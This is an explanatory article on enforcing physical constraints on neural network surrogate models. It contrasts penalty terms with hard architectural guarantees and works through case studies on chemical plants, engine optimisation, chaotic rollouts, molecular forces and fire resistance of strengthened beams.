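# Hard constraints on neural network outputs and their derivatives

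## What does it mean to constrain a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes those numbers until the function reproduces a set of examples, and people then use it on new inputs. Scientists and engineers often replace slow simulations with networks. In these problems, the right answer has properties that hold regardless of the examples. For instance, mass is conserved, and a heavier load never makes a beam bend less. Constraining a network means requiring its answers to have such a property. The constraint can apply to the network's output, to the rate at which the output changes as the input changes, or to the output's uncertainty.

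### Networks, losses and surrogates

A standard neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a matrix of weights, adds a list of offsets (the biases), and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. One common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without activations, the layers would be equivalent to one matrix multiplication and one addition, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships.

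Mendez (2024), in *Fundamentals of Regression*, unfolds a toy network with one input, one output, and two layers in between that hold two and three units. As a single formula it reads

y = a(W₃ a(W₂ a(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

where a is the activation, the W's are weights and the b's are biases. Even this network has 17 numbers to tune. AlexNet, the image classifier that changed computer vision in 2012, has 60 million. It is usual to write w for all the weights and biases together and f(x; w) for the output at input x.

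Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network fits. The most popular choice is the mean squared error over n examples,

J(w) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))²

An optimiser computes how the loss J changes with each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower J, and repeats this many times. No step involves mass or load. The loss measures only the average error on the training examples, and as Mendez points out, a good fit to those examples guarantees nothing at new inputs.

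A surrogate model is a fast learned stand-in for a slow simulation, experiment or optimisation. *The BdryMatérn GP* (Ding, Mak and Wu, 2025) mentions that one simulated collision of heavy ions can take thousands of hours of processor time, and that some aerospace studies are limited to tens of runs. The modeller runs the simulator at a chosen set of input settings, fits a model to the results, and then queries the model at settings that nobody simulated. This makes it possible to search through designs, control a machine in real time, or work back from an observed effect to its cause, all of which may take millions of queries. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cautions that a surrogate inherits the limitations of its simulator and adds its own approximation error. That approximation error can be large with only tens of runs, so it is very useful to know a fact that holds at every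 input setting.

### Values, slopes and variances

If a water pipe with inflow x splits into two pipes with outflows y₁ and y₂, and nothing leaks, then y₁ + y₂ = x. This is a constraint on values. A network trained on measurements might predict outflows of 6.1 and 3.8 for an inflow of 10. Both predictions may be close to the true outflows, but they add up to 9.9. The amount by which an output misses a constraint is called the violation, which here is 0.1.

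A slope, or derivative, is the rate at which an output changes as an input changes. If x is the load on a beam and y its deflection, more load never means less deflection, so the slope ∂y/∂x must be at least zero at every load. A surrogate can be accurate to a fraction of a millimetre and still predict that deflection falls as load rises over a short range. In the mechanics of materials, *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025) imposes the same condition on a set of inputs and outputs, requiring that no output fall when any input rises. Slopes can also be constrained at edges. A perfectly insulated wall lets no heat through, so the temperature there must have zero slope perpendicular to the wall. This is a Neumann condition, while a prescribed value at the edge is a Dirichlet condition.

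The third target is the variance. Some surrogates return a predictive variance with each value, which indicates how far to trust it. Ding and colleagues use a beam as the example here too. As the beam's length approaches zero, its displacement under a fixed force must also approach zero. Because this limit is known without any simulation, the variance should approach zero there as well. A prediction of zero, give or take two millimetres, would have the right value but too large a variance. Their model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance by formula, but the same requirement applies to a neural network.

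Covariance measures how the errors in a model's outputs vary together. In the pipe, any overshoot in y₁ has to come with an equal undershoot in y₂, so the two outflows have the same variance and their covariance is minus that variance. A model that gives the two flows independent error bars contradicts the conservation law even if its best guesses add up correctly. According to *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026), methods for constraining networks often apply the constraint only to single predicted numbers and leave out the uncertainty.

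### How a program finds a network's slopes

To constrain a slope one first has to compute it, and for this there is an exact method, automatic differentiation. Any numerical program, a network included, boils down to a long series of elementary operations whose derivatives everyone knows. The chain rule of calculus combines them. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, work through the function

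y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂)

at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. To find the slope with respect to x₁, the program carries along, next to each intermediate number, the rate at which that number changes with x₁. The logarithm changes at a rate of 1/2, the product at a rate of 5, and the sine not at all, so the slope is 5.5. The only error is the computer's rounding. The older alternative is to nudge the input by a small step and see how far the output moves. It suffers from approximation error if the step is large and from rounding error if the step is tiny.

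The same rule applied to a network with a single hidden unit, y = v·tanh(wx + b), gives the slope

∂y/∂x = v·w·(1 − tanh²(wx + b))

The bracket is always positive, so the sign of the slope depends only on the product of the two weights. In larger networks the formula is longer, but the slope is still a function of the same weights as the value, so a designer can influence it through those weights. With several inputs and outputs, the slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of output and input. Constraints on the values also constrain the Jacobian. For example, differentiating y₁ + y₂ = x shows that the two slopes of the pipe network must add up to 1. Finding the slopes takes little extra computation, since training already runs a backward pass to find how the loss responds to the weights, and Baydin and colleagues note that the same pass can also compute the response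 to the inputs.

A neural network can fit a function's values closely and still get its slopes wrong. In *DAE-HardNet*, Golder, Roy and Hasan (2025) trained a plain network to return the two roots y₁ and y₂ of the quadratic Y² − x₁Y + x₂ = 0. They measured its accuracy by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The network scored above 0.998 on the roots but −4.1 on the slope of y₁ with respect to x₁. A version that forced its outputs to obey y₁ + y₂ = x₁ and y₁y₂ = x₂ scored 1.0000 on every value and every slope. That perfect score owes a lot to the example, since two equations for two unknowns leave almost nothing to learn. Most real constraints determine far less, so the plain network's failure is the more instructive result.

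### Equalities, inequalities and where they apply

Golder and colleagues write equalities as h = 0 and inequalities as g ≤ 0, and they list differential equations and the conditions at the start and the edges separately. The difference between an equality and an inequality matters in practice. An inequality such as "the concentration is not negative" leaves a roomy region, and an unconstrained network may stay inside it most of the time without any help. An equality such as the pipe balance leaves only a thin line, which an unconstrained network will practically never hit exactly. For constraints that are linear in the output, one notation covers both. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, write

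bₗ(x) ≤ A(x)·y ≤ bᵤ(x)

where A(x) is a matrix of coefficients and the b's are lower and upper limits. Setting the two limits equal turns the inequality into an equality. For the pipe, A is the row (1, 1) and both limits are x.

Constraints also differ in where they apply. *SNAP-FM* (2026) contrasts an initial value, which constrains a simulation only at time zero, with conservation of mass, which constrains it at each time step. The rule about the beam is even more demanding because it covers every load in a continuous range. Even if the rule holds at a thousand tested loads, the curve could still dip between them.

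Other constraints fall on totals. Baez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, require that a predicted field u, added up over all of space, equal a known amount c(t) at each time t:

∫ u(x, t) dx = c(t)

If u is the velocity of a fluid, this total represents its momentum, and the total of u² represents its energy. The test applies only to the total, so no single value of u can pass or fail it. A computer cannot add up infinitely many points, so Baez and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over a grid, with 256 points in their one-dimensional problems, and their method controls that sum.

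The outputs that satisfy every constraint for a given input x form the feasible set, S(x), which usually changes with x. If neither outflow of the pipe can be negative, the feasible set at an inflow of 10 is the line segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and at an inflow of 4 it is the segment from (4, 0) to (0, 4). Min and Azizan give a small example with an inequality, in which the first output must be at least x times the second. If the network returns (3, 5), the output satisfies the constraint at x = 0.5, because 3 is more than 2.5. At x = 1 the same output violates it, and the nearest feasible point is (4, 4).

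A feasible set can also be empty, for example if a plant has to deliver more water than it receives. No network can then satisfy the constraints, so *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every input has at least one permitted output. The set can also consist of separate pieces. For example, a robot may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of a left path and a right path may hit the obstacle.

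### Penalty or guarantee

There are two ways to make a network respect S(x). A soft constraint, or penalty, changes the loss:

L(w) = J(w) + λ × violation²

The user chooses λ, which sets how heavily a violation counts relative to a poor fit. For the conserved totals above, the violation is the gap between the predicted and known amounts, averaged over time steps. In a physics-informed neural network (PINN), it is the amount by which the output fails to satisfy a differential equation at a sample of points, with derivatives computed by automatic differentiation. The penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, and training will generally leave a small violation if that gives a better fit.

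A hard constraint leaves the loss alone and changes the network:

f(x; w) ∈ S(x) for every input x and every setting of the weights w

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) makes this the design requirement for networks that steer machines. The condition must hold for every setting of the weights, including the random weights before training and the weights left by training that went badly, and at inputs far from any example. The constraint therefore cannot depend on what the network learned. In the pipe, the designer can let the network predict y₁ and compute the other flow as y₂ = x − y₁. The two flows then add up to x even if y₁ is badly wrong, though preventing a negative y₂ takes a further device. Mendez gives an example from fluid flow, where the fluid stands still at a solid wall. The designer multiplies the network's output by a function that is zero at the wall, so the predicted velocity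 there is zero whatever the network returns.

The word "hard" is also used more loosely. Mendez applies it to training that minimises an objective J subject to an equation, where the equation holds only as accurately as the optimiser has solved the problem. Chung and Kousik's requirement is stricter because it does not depend on the optimiser. Computers still round numbers, and Baez and colleagues use "guarantee" to mean that the only remaining errors come from the data and from machine precision.

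### Why a close fit can still break a limit

Suitable neural networks can come as close as anyone likes to a function that obeys a constraint, but this does not guarantee that the networks obey it too. A family of networks has the universal approximation property for a class of functions if, for any function in the class and any margin ε above zero, some network in the family stays within ε of the function. Min and Azizan recall the classical result that networks with one hidden layer, as wide as necessary, have this property for continuous functions on a closed and bounded range if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. Kurt Hornik proved a version in 1991 that covers first and second derivatives along with values, provided the activation is smooth, bounded and not constant. *Neural Network Convergence for Variational Inequalities* (2025) restates this version.

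But a network within ε of the true function can be on either side of it. If a concentration decays to exactly zero, a network that tracks it to within 0.001 everywhere may still return a negative concentration, such as −0.0005, at the end. Min and Azizan expect the problem to be worst where the true function barely meets the limit. Hornik's version does not solve the problem for slopes, because where a curve is flat its slope is exactly zero, and a network whose slope is within ε of zero may be falling. The problem is worse for equality constraints, because the true function lies on the limit at every input.

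For inequality constraints, a network that is both feasible and close to the true function does exist. If the true function stays more than ε from the limit, any network within ε of it satisfies the constraint. If the true function touches the limit, we can approximate a target shifted inward by ε instead. Any network within ε of that target satisfies the constraint and is at most 2ε from the true function. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network, and an ordinary loss does not favour it over an equally close network that violates the constraint.

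A network can easily satisfy a constraint and still be useless. Min and Azizan give the example of a network that always returns the same number below 1, which satisfies the constraint "the output is less than 1". A designer wants a family of networks that can never leave the feasible set but can come arbitrarily close to every function that stays inside it. Min and Azizan prove that their construction has this property when the constraints are linear in the output, and Zhao and colleagues prove the same for theirs.

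## What goes wrong when a surrogate model breaks its constraints?

The pipe network predicted outflows of 6.1 and 3.8 for an inflow of 10, losing 1% of the water. That is accurate enough for someone who only wants to know roughly how the flow divides. But a small violation can become a large error when a further calculation uses the output, for example when a second model takes it as input, an optimiser searches over it, or the same model takes it back as input thousands of times.

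Broken constraints and bad predictions tend to occur together, so it is easy to blame a failure on the wrong one. A simple test is whether enforcing the constraint, with nothing else changed, would have prevented the failure. The answer varies a lot between cases.

### Chains of models

A chemical plant consists of connected units, such as reactors, heaters and distillation columns. Engineers often train one surrogate per unit and connect them, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Suppose each surrogate returns 0.5% more mass than it receives. Then 100 kg becomes 100.5 kg after one unit, and after 20 units it is

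100 × 1.005²⁰ ≈ 110.5 kg

The plant model's output includes 10.5 kg of mass that never entered the plant, although no single unit is off by more than 0.5%. The total error is slightly more than 20 × 0.5% = 10% because each unit also increases the excess from earlier units.

This calculation assumes that all the errors have the same sign, which is reasonable because a trained network is a fixed function. If its output is slightly too high in some operating range, it is too high every time the plant runs there, and 20 similar units that share one surrogate will all err in the same direction. If each unit were instead equally likely to gain or lose 0.5%, independently of the others, most of the errors would cancel and the typical total would be about 0.5% × √20, or 2.2%.

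Recycling has the same effect with far fewer units. Many plants return unreacted material to the start of the process. Suppose a unit receives 5 kg of fresh feed per minute, plus 95% of its own output. If the unit conserves mass, the flow F through it settles where F = 5 + 0.95F, which gives 100 kg per minute. If a surrogate adds 0.5% to the mass, the equation becomes F = 5 + 0.95 × 1.005 × F, and the flow settles at 110.5 kg per minute, about the same error as a chain of 20 units would produce. If the plant returns 99.6% of the output, more material comes back than went in (0.996 × 1.005 is just above 1), and the predicted flow grows without limit.

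Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, chemical engineers at Texas A&M University, write in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) that even small violations in one component can accumulate and propagate through connected units until the model of the whole system is no longer valid. They give this as a main reason for building constraints into a network, but they don't quantify the effect. The arithmetic shows that it exists, but its size in a working plant model depends on the signs of the errors and on how much material the plant recycles.

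The extra 10.5 kg comes entirely from the broken constraint, since surrogates that conserve mass exactly cannot create any, however many an engineer connects. They can still send mass to the wrong place. If each unit sends 0.5% too much of an impurity down the main line and correspondingly less to the waste line, the total and impurity balances both hold, but after 20 units the main line carries about 10.5% too much impurity. This is an accuracy error, which enforcing mass balances does not prevent.

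### Optimisers and the errors they select

An optimiser that searches a surrogate's inputs for the best predicted result tends to pick points where the surrogate's errors make the result look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 candidate engines all emit 10 grams of a pollutant, and a surrogate's predictions scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 1 gram. The predictions are right on average, but the lowest of the 1,000 is, on average, about 3.2 grams too low, so the optimiser returns an engine with predicted emissions of about 6.8 grams that actually emits 10. The scatter is usually wider where data are sparse, so the chosen candidate is likely to come from there.

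*Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer, 2021) gives a striking example of this. Simulating even a short drive with a detailed engine code can take hours, so the paper replaces the code with a network trained on 64 trips, each with 1,500 observations taken one second apart. The network predicted nitrogen oxide, carbon monoxide and torque from the fuel injected, the engine speed and the compression ratio. The optimiser had to choose one compression ratio for a 25-minute trip, and the fuel and engine speed for every second of it, to minimise a weighted sum of the two pollutants while delivering the torque the trip required.

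The best engine it found had negative predicted emissions. Limiting each input to the range seen in the data did not help, because the problem was the combination of inputs. If fuel and engine speed mostly rise together in the data, a high speed with very little fuel is within both ranges but far from every example. Yang and colleagues plotted the solution and found it in an area with no training data.

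To fix this, they confined the inputs to the convex hull of the training inputs, the set of all weighted averages of the data points. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The optimiser then stopped returning nonsensical engines, and its solutions looked like the training data.

A negative emission breaks an obvious constraint on values, but here extrapolation caused the violation. If the designer had replaced every negative output with zero, the optimiser would still have gone to the empty region and returned an engine with zero emissions, which is just as false and harder to notice. The effective remedy acted on the inputs instead.

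Restricting the optimiser to the hull of the training data can exclude the true minimum, which, as Yang and colleagues point out, may lie far from that data. To find it, a modeller would have to repeatedly optimise the surrogate, run the real simulator at the solution, add the result to the data, and retrain. The hull also doesn't guarantee good coverage, since it can enclose empty space between two clusters of data.

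In process engineering, Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher (2026) caution in *PL-KKT-hPINN* that an optimiser may search poorly sampled regions, so a low training error does not guarantee a result that is feasible or optimal for the real process. Although their paper is about forcing a network to obey nonlinear balance equations, here they advise modellers to avoid overfitting and to keep the surrogate accurate enough to limit extrapolation errors, which fits the engine case.

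Output constraints can prevent an optimiser from exploiting some of a surrogate's errors. Suppose a plant surrogate predicts an output mass that exceeds the input mass by 0.5% on average, but by 3% in one corner of the operating range. An optimiser that maximises product will tend to choose that corner, because the extra mass requires no raw material. An exact mass balance removes this false advantage, but the optimiser can still exploit errors in how the surrogate divides the mass between product and waste.

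### Rollouts that grow without limit

In a rollout, a surrogate predicts a system's state one step ahead, uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats. Every step after the first therefore starts from a slightly wrong state. In a chaotic system, such as the weather or a turbulent fluid, two nearly identical states drift apart exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. If this rate is 1 per unit of time, an initial error of 0.001 grows to 1 after ln(1000) ≈ 6.9 units. Making the initial state a thousand times more accurate delays this by only another 6.9 units.

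No surrogate can avoid this, and neither can a perfect simulator that starts from an imperfect measurement. Researchers therefore judge long rollouts by whether they reproduce the right statistics, such as how strongly the system fluctuates at each frequency, rather than the right state at each moment. This is sensible because many chaotic systems are dissipative, meaning that they lose energy when they have too much of it and so always return to a bounded region and stay there.

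A network trained on such a system may have no such tendency. Its errors can carry the state slightly outside the region that the training data cover. The network has no examples there of the state moving back, so the next step may lead further out, until the numbers overflow. The broken constraint is a bound on the whole rollout, and a single step may still look good.

*New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems*, an MIT news article by Chandler (20 November 2026), describes a method that rules this out. Sunbochen Tang, Azizan and Themistoklis Sapsis published the method in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In an earlier preprint, *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity*, Tang, Sapsis and Azizan (2024) set out the method and a series of experiments. They trained networks on three standard chaotic systems and ran each network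 for 50,000 steps from 25 starting points.

On Lorenz 96, a toy model of the atmosphere that had five variables here, 24 of the plain network's 25 runs grew without bound. On a simplified Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts, 6 of 25 did. On Lorenz 63, the three-variable system behind the famous butterfly picture, none did. Tang and colleagues suggest that Lorenz 63 is much more dissipative than the other two, which may have kept the plain network's runs bounded. If even one run is infinite, the average over all 25 has no finite value.

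The constrained version learns an energy function V(x) alongside the dynamics, and a threshold c. V is a quadratic function, so the states with V ≤ c form an ellipsoid. A final layer then adjusts the network's predicted rate of change so that

dV/dt + V(x) − c ≤ 0

holds at every state. Take one variable with V = x² and c = 1. At x = 2 the energy is 4, so it has to fall at a rate of at least 3. Since dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt, this means that dx/dt may be at most −0.75. If the network returns +1, the layer changes it to −0.75, and if the network returns −2, the layer leaves it alone. At x = 0.5, inside the region, any rate up to +0.75 is allowed. The state can gain energy there, which a chaotic system needs to do. Outside the region, the excess energy V − c shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), so every path ends up in the ellipsoid or approaches it, whatever the weights are.

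The inequality alone would allow an ellipsoid so large that the bound, though true, would be useless. Tang and colleagues therefore add the ellipsoid's volume to the training loss. The bound is still a hard constraint, but its tightness depends on this soft penalty.

All the constrained runs stayed bounded, and their statistics were good. The error in the energy spectrum was 0.002% on Lorenz 96 and 0.003% on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system. On Lorenz 63, where the plain network was already stable, the constrained network's error was about a sixth larger. The inequality alone would not have ensured good statistics, since a network whose every path settled at the centre of the ellipsoid would also satisfy it.

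The missing bound directly caused the runaway runs, since adding it to the same kind of network removed them. The runs were triggered when the network had to extrapolate beyond its training data. The Lorenz 96 training set held four paths of 500 steps, or 2,000 states in all, and a rollout of 50,000 steps will inevitably reach states that those paths missed. More data would probably have made the failures rarer without ruling them out.

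There is a gap between the theorem and the computer. The inequality concerns a continuous path, while a program moves in finite steps, here of 0.01 time units, and a step can overshoot. Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, remove the gap by constraining the next state directly:

V(next state) ≤ α · max(V(current state), c)

where α is slightly below 1. With α = 0.99, a state with ten times the threshold energy is back inside the region within 230 steps. They applied this to the full Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, including a turbulent case, and obtained stable long forecasts with realistic statistics.

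### Forces that heat the water

Molecular dynamics simulates matter by repeatedly computing the force on every atom and moving all the atoms forward by a tiny time step. Accurate forces come from slow quantum-mechanical calculations, so chemists use neural networks as surrogates. Real forces between atoms are the negative gradient of an energy. A surrogate's forces have this property by construction if the network outputs the energy and automatic differentiation computes the forces from it. That step makes a simulation about two to three times slower, and several recent models skip it and predict the forces directly.

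A force error small enough to look excellent on a test set can still make a simulated system gain energy steadily. Consider a ball on a spring that travels in a circle, with a model that adds a sideways force 0.4% as strong as the spring's, always in the direction of motion. The ball gains about 2.5% in energy each lap, so its energy doubles after 28 laps. The added force cannot be the slope of any energy function, because the function would need two different values at the same point.

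In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) measured this effect in simulated water. If forces are the slope of an energy, their Jacobian is symmetric, so moving atom A changes the force on atom B exactly as much as moving B changes the force on A. Their measure λ is the size of the Jacobian's antisymmetric part relative to the whole, and it runs from 0 for a symmetric Jacobian to 1. The best direct-force network they trained had a λ of 0.004, the same as the ball on the spring. ORB, a general-purpose model, had 0.015.

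Bigi and colleagues then simulated an isolated body of water, whose total energy must stay constant. When the forces were computed from an energy, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. When the network predicted forces directly, the water heated up at about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). At a steady rate, water at 300 kelvin would reach 600 kelvin within 43 picoseconds. They also ran simulations of 1,000 picoseconds, and chemists often need longer ones. The ORB model heated the water ten times faster than the direct-force network, but it was at a disadvantage because it had not been trained on this set of water data.

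Simulators often control temperature with a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities. Bigi and colleagues tested whether two kinds of thermostat could remove the heat. A thermostat that acts on each atom separately held the temperature to within half a degree if it acted strongly enough, but it also slowed the diffusion of the molecules by a factor of about five. The simulation then has to run that much longer to explore the same range of configurations, which cancels the gain in speed. A thermostat that acts only on the total kinetic energy disturbs the motion less. With ORB, it kept the average temperature within 1 degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

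Searches for a molecule's stable shape can also fail. They follow the forces downhill in energy and stop when the forces vanish, but if the forces are not the gradient of any energy, the search can go around a loop forever. In the water tests, the least accurate direct-force model failed completely, while the more accurate ones reached a stable arrangement with a suitable algorithm.

Part of the drift comes from inaccurate forces. The direct-force network had a force error of 24.8 meV/Å, compared with 19.4 for its counterpart. More accurate models tend to have a smaller λ, so Bigi and colleagues expect some of the problems to shrink as models and data sets grow. But a model whose forces are the slope of an energy gains no energy around a closed loop, even if its energy function is badly wrong. It would simulate the wrong liquid at a steady total energy. So the broken constraint makes the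 drift possible, and the accuracy determines how fast it is. Of the five cases, this is the one in which violating a slope condition does the most damage by itself.

Other violations by direct-force models are much easier to repair. If the predicted forces do not add up to zero, they would set the whole sample in motion, but a program can subtract the excess at each step. Energy conservation cannot be repaired this way because it depends on how the forces vary with position, so a single set of forces is not enough to check it.

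Bigi and colleagues recommend keeping direct forces, but in a network that also predicts the energy. Training starts with direct forces, which takes little compute, and then fine-tunes the energy output so that its slopes match the true forces. In a simulation, the fast direct forces move the atoms, and at every eighth step the forces derived from the energy correct the accumulated error. The results were essentially indistinguishable from those of a simulation with energy-based forces throughout, and the run was only about 20% slower than one with direct forces alone. The hydrogen and oxygen temperatures were both within 0.1 degrees of the target.

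### The fire resistance of strengthened beams

Builders strengthen old concrete beams by gluing strips of fibre-reinforced polymer to them. The glue softens at 60 to 120 °C, so the beams need insulation, and engineers have to know how many minutes such a beam would survive in a fire. Overestimating this time is dangerous, while underestimating it only wastes insulation. In *Physics-guided neural network with an asymmetric safety loss for fire resistance prediction*, Poudel and Kandel trained a surrogate on 21,386 simulated fires and then checked it against 50 real furnace tests not used in training.

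Their network has nine constraints. Six concern slopes. The survival time must not fall with thicker insulation, deeper insulation or a more heat-resistant glue, and must not rise with a more conductive insulation, a heavier load or a higher load ratio, which is the load as a percentage of what the cold beam can carry. Two are bounds. The survival time must not be negative, and the strength left at failure must not exceed the original strength. The last requires beams loaded beyond 100% of their capacity to fail within five minutes. All nine are soft constraints, added as terms in the training loss, although the paper uses the word "enforcing" for them.

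Poudel and Kandel raised each of the six inputs by a quarter of a standard deviation, which for insulation thickness means about 2.6 mm, and counted the beams whose predicted time moved in the impossible direction by more than half a minute. A network without penalties failed this test for at least one input on 67.7% of the beams. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, failed on 55.3%, although it was the most accurate model on the simulated test data. Adding penalties to the network cut the rate to 16.4%, and also adding an asymmetric loss, which counts an over-prediction four times as heavily as an under-prediction, cut it to 6.6%. A slope with the wrong sign is a failure even in an accurate model, because designers use the surrogate to predict the effect of adding insulation.

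On the furnace tests, the worst unsafe error was 31.7 minutes for the full network and 210.2 minutes for the unconstrained control. Both figures depend on what Poudel and Kandel call a deployment guard, which moves every input outside the training range to the edge of that range before the network receives it. The table gives each model's largest over-prediction in minutes with and without the guard, and the number of beams (out of 50) it over-predicted with the guard.

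| Model | Worst unsafe error, no guard | Worst unsafe error, with guard | Beams over-predicted, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained control | 618.2 | 210.2 | 18 |
| Constraint penalties only | 773.4 | 145.4 | 19 |
| Asymmetric loss only | 680.2 | 104.6 | 15 |
| Penalties and asymmetric loss | 325.0 | 31.7 | 13 |
| XGBoost | 60.8 | 60.8 | 23 |

Without the guard, the full network over-predicted one beam by 325 minutes, and the network with penalties alone did worse than the control. The guard reduced the full network's worst error by a factor of ten. It made no difference to XGBoost, because decision trees return averages of training values and hardly extrapolate. With the guard in place, the penalties and the asymmetric loss each helped, and combining them helped much more than either alone.

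The large errors came mainly from extrapolation. None of the 50 real beams lay entirely within the range of the simulations. The simulated steel had yield strengths between 414 and 460 megapascals, while the real steel ranged from 364 to 591, and the strongest was more than nine standard deviations beyond the edge of the training data. None of the six slope constraints applies to steel strength, so a network that satisfied all six exactly could still have predicted absurdly long survival times for beams with strong steel. A hard upper limit on survival time would have capped the error, but none of the nine constraints sets one.

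The worst error is also low partly because the network tends to predict times that are too short. With the guard, the full network underpredicted by 36.9 minutes on average, and its R² over all 50 beams was −0.08, slightly worse than always guessing the average. A model that returned 12 minutes for every beam, the shortest time in the furnace tests, would have had no unsafe errors. Errors on the safe side are preferable when screening designs. Poudel and Kandel report that no model they tried had real predictive skill on the 40 beams furthest from the training data, and they conclude that the simulations need to cover a wider range of materials.

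The guard is the only hard element in the system, since it holds for every setting of the weights, but it constrains only the inputs. It also makes the network predict for a beam with weaker steel than the real one. And it conflicts with the ninth constraint, the penalty from which the network learned that an overloaded beam fails within five minutes. With the guard on, the network never receives an overloaded beam. The simulated load ratios stop at 73.5%, so for a beam loaded to 110% of its capacity, the network would receive a load ratio of at most 73.5%. The furnace tests did not expose this conflict because their highest load ratio was 66%.

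## What does a penalty term achieve, and what does it leave open?

Poudel and Kandel's penalties still left impossible predictions for about one in six strengthened beams. Penalties allow such predictions because the data can outweigh them and because they act only at the inputs where the program computes them.

### A penalty with one unknown

Suppose a network has to return a single number y, the measurement is 3, and the constraint is y ≤ 1. With a quadratic penalty, the loss is

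(y − 3)² + λ · max(0, y − 1)²

Above the limit, the slope of this loss is 2(y − 3) + 2λ(y − 1). Setting the slope to zero gives the minimum,

y = (3 + λ) / (1 + λ)

and the violation, y − 1, is 2 / (1 + λ). At λ = 1 the answer is y = 2, halfway between the measurement and the limit, with a violation of 1. At λ = 99 the violation is 0.02. It keeps shrinking as λ grows, but no finite λ makes it zero. The penalty pushes y down with a strength of 2λ times the violation, so at the limit itself it does not push at all, while the measurement still pulls y up with a strength of 4.

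If the measurement were 0.8, the best fit would satisfy the constraint and the penalty would be zero. Good data rarely violate a true law by as much as a measurement of 3 violates a limit of 1. But noise causes small violations in the data, and a network of limited size also trades errors at one input against errors at another.

A very large λ makes training harder. The curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes, is 2 below the limit and 2(1 + λ) above it. Gradient descent changes each unknown by the step size times the slope, and it overshoots further every time if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. At λ = 99, the step size therefore can't exceed 0.01. Suppose a second output z has no constraint and a loss of (z − 5)². A step size of 0.005 is ideal for y, but it reduces the error in z by only 1% per step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 230 steps. At λ =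 9,999, the ideal step size for y is 100 times smaller, and the same reduction takes about 23,000 steps. Without the penalty, a step size of 0.5 would solve for both outputs in one step. Mathematicians call the penalized problem ill-conditioned because its curvature differs so much between the outputs.

One way to avoid a huge λ is to penalise y above 0.95 instead of above 1. At λ = 99 the answer is then about 0.97, which satisfies the real limit. Another is a linear penalty, λ · max(0, y − 1), which pushes with the same strength however small the violation is. Any λ of 4 or more then gives exactly y = 1. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, state the general rule that a linear penalty can be exact at a finite weight, while a quadratic one is generally exact only in the limit of infinite weight. Both methods require the user to know roughly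 how strongly the data loss pushes y past the limit. The slope of the linear penalty also jumps at the limit, so an optimiser with a fixed step size steps back and forth across it.

### Inputs the penalty does not reach

Even a penalty that works perfectly at the training inputs has no direct effect at other inputs. Min and Azizan show how much this can matter with a target function that has four pieces between x = −2 and x = 2, each with its own upper or lower limit. They trained networks on 50 labelled points drawn at random between −1.2 and 1.2, and tested them on 401 points over the whole range. In a second version, the training points covered the whole range too. The table gives the mean squared error and the largest violation, averaged over five runs.

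| Network | Error, data from −1.2 to 1.2 | Largest violation | Error, data from −2 to 2 | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| With penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| With hard constraint | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

With the narrow data, the penalised network had larger errors and larger violations than the plain one. The gap in error is a little more than two standard deviations, which is weak evidence that the penalty did harm but much better evidence that it did not help. Min and Azizan computed the penalty at the 50 labelled points, where the labels already satisfy the limits, and neither network was constrained beyond 1.2.

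The hard-constrained network has a final layer that moves any output beyond a limit back to that limit, at every input. Its accuracy depends heavily on how tight the limits are. At x = −2 the output must be at least 5, and the true value is exactly 5. At x = 2 the output must be at most −1.5, and the true value is −2. A looser limit would have been enforced just as strictly but would have given much less information about the function's values. When the data covered the whole range, the hard constraint removed the violations but did not improve the accuracy.

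A penalty needs no labels, so Min and Azizan could also have applied it at unlabelled inputs out to −2 and 2, which would have made the comparison fairer. But sampling more widely only works well when there are few input variables. Ten points per axis make 100 points for two variables and ten billion for ten. Wiedemann and colleagues trained networks to be convex (curving upwards in every direction), with 10,000 fresh penalty points at each training step. The penalised network's worst violation was about 0.002 with two input variables and about 0.02 with three. With four or five, every run had violations.

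Penalties did much better in Min and Azizan's other experiments. When a network steered a simulated vehicle around two obstacles, a penalty cut the largest violation from 157.62 to 6.92. The vehicle's path also had a lower objective value than the hard-constrained network's, 480 against 519, partly because it violated the constraints. Penalties are least suited to equalities. In another test, with 50 equations and 50 inequalities, the penalised network met the inequalities but missed all 50 equations, by about 0.1 on average.

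### Training failures in PINNs

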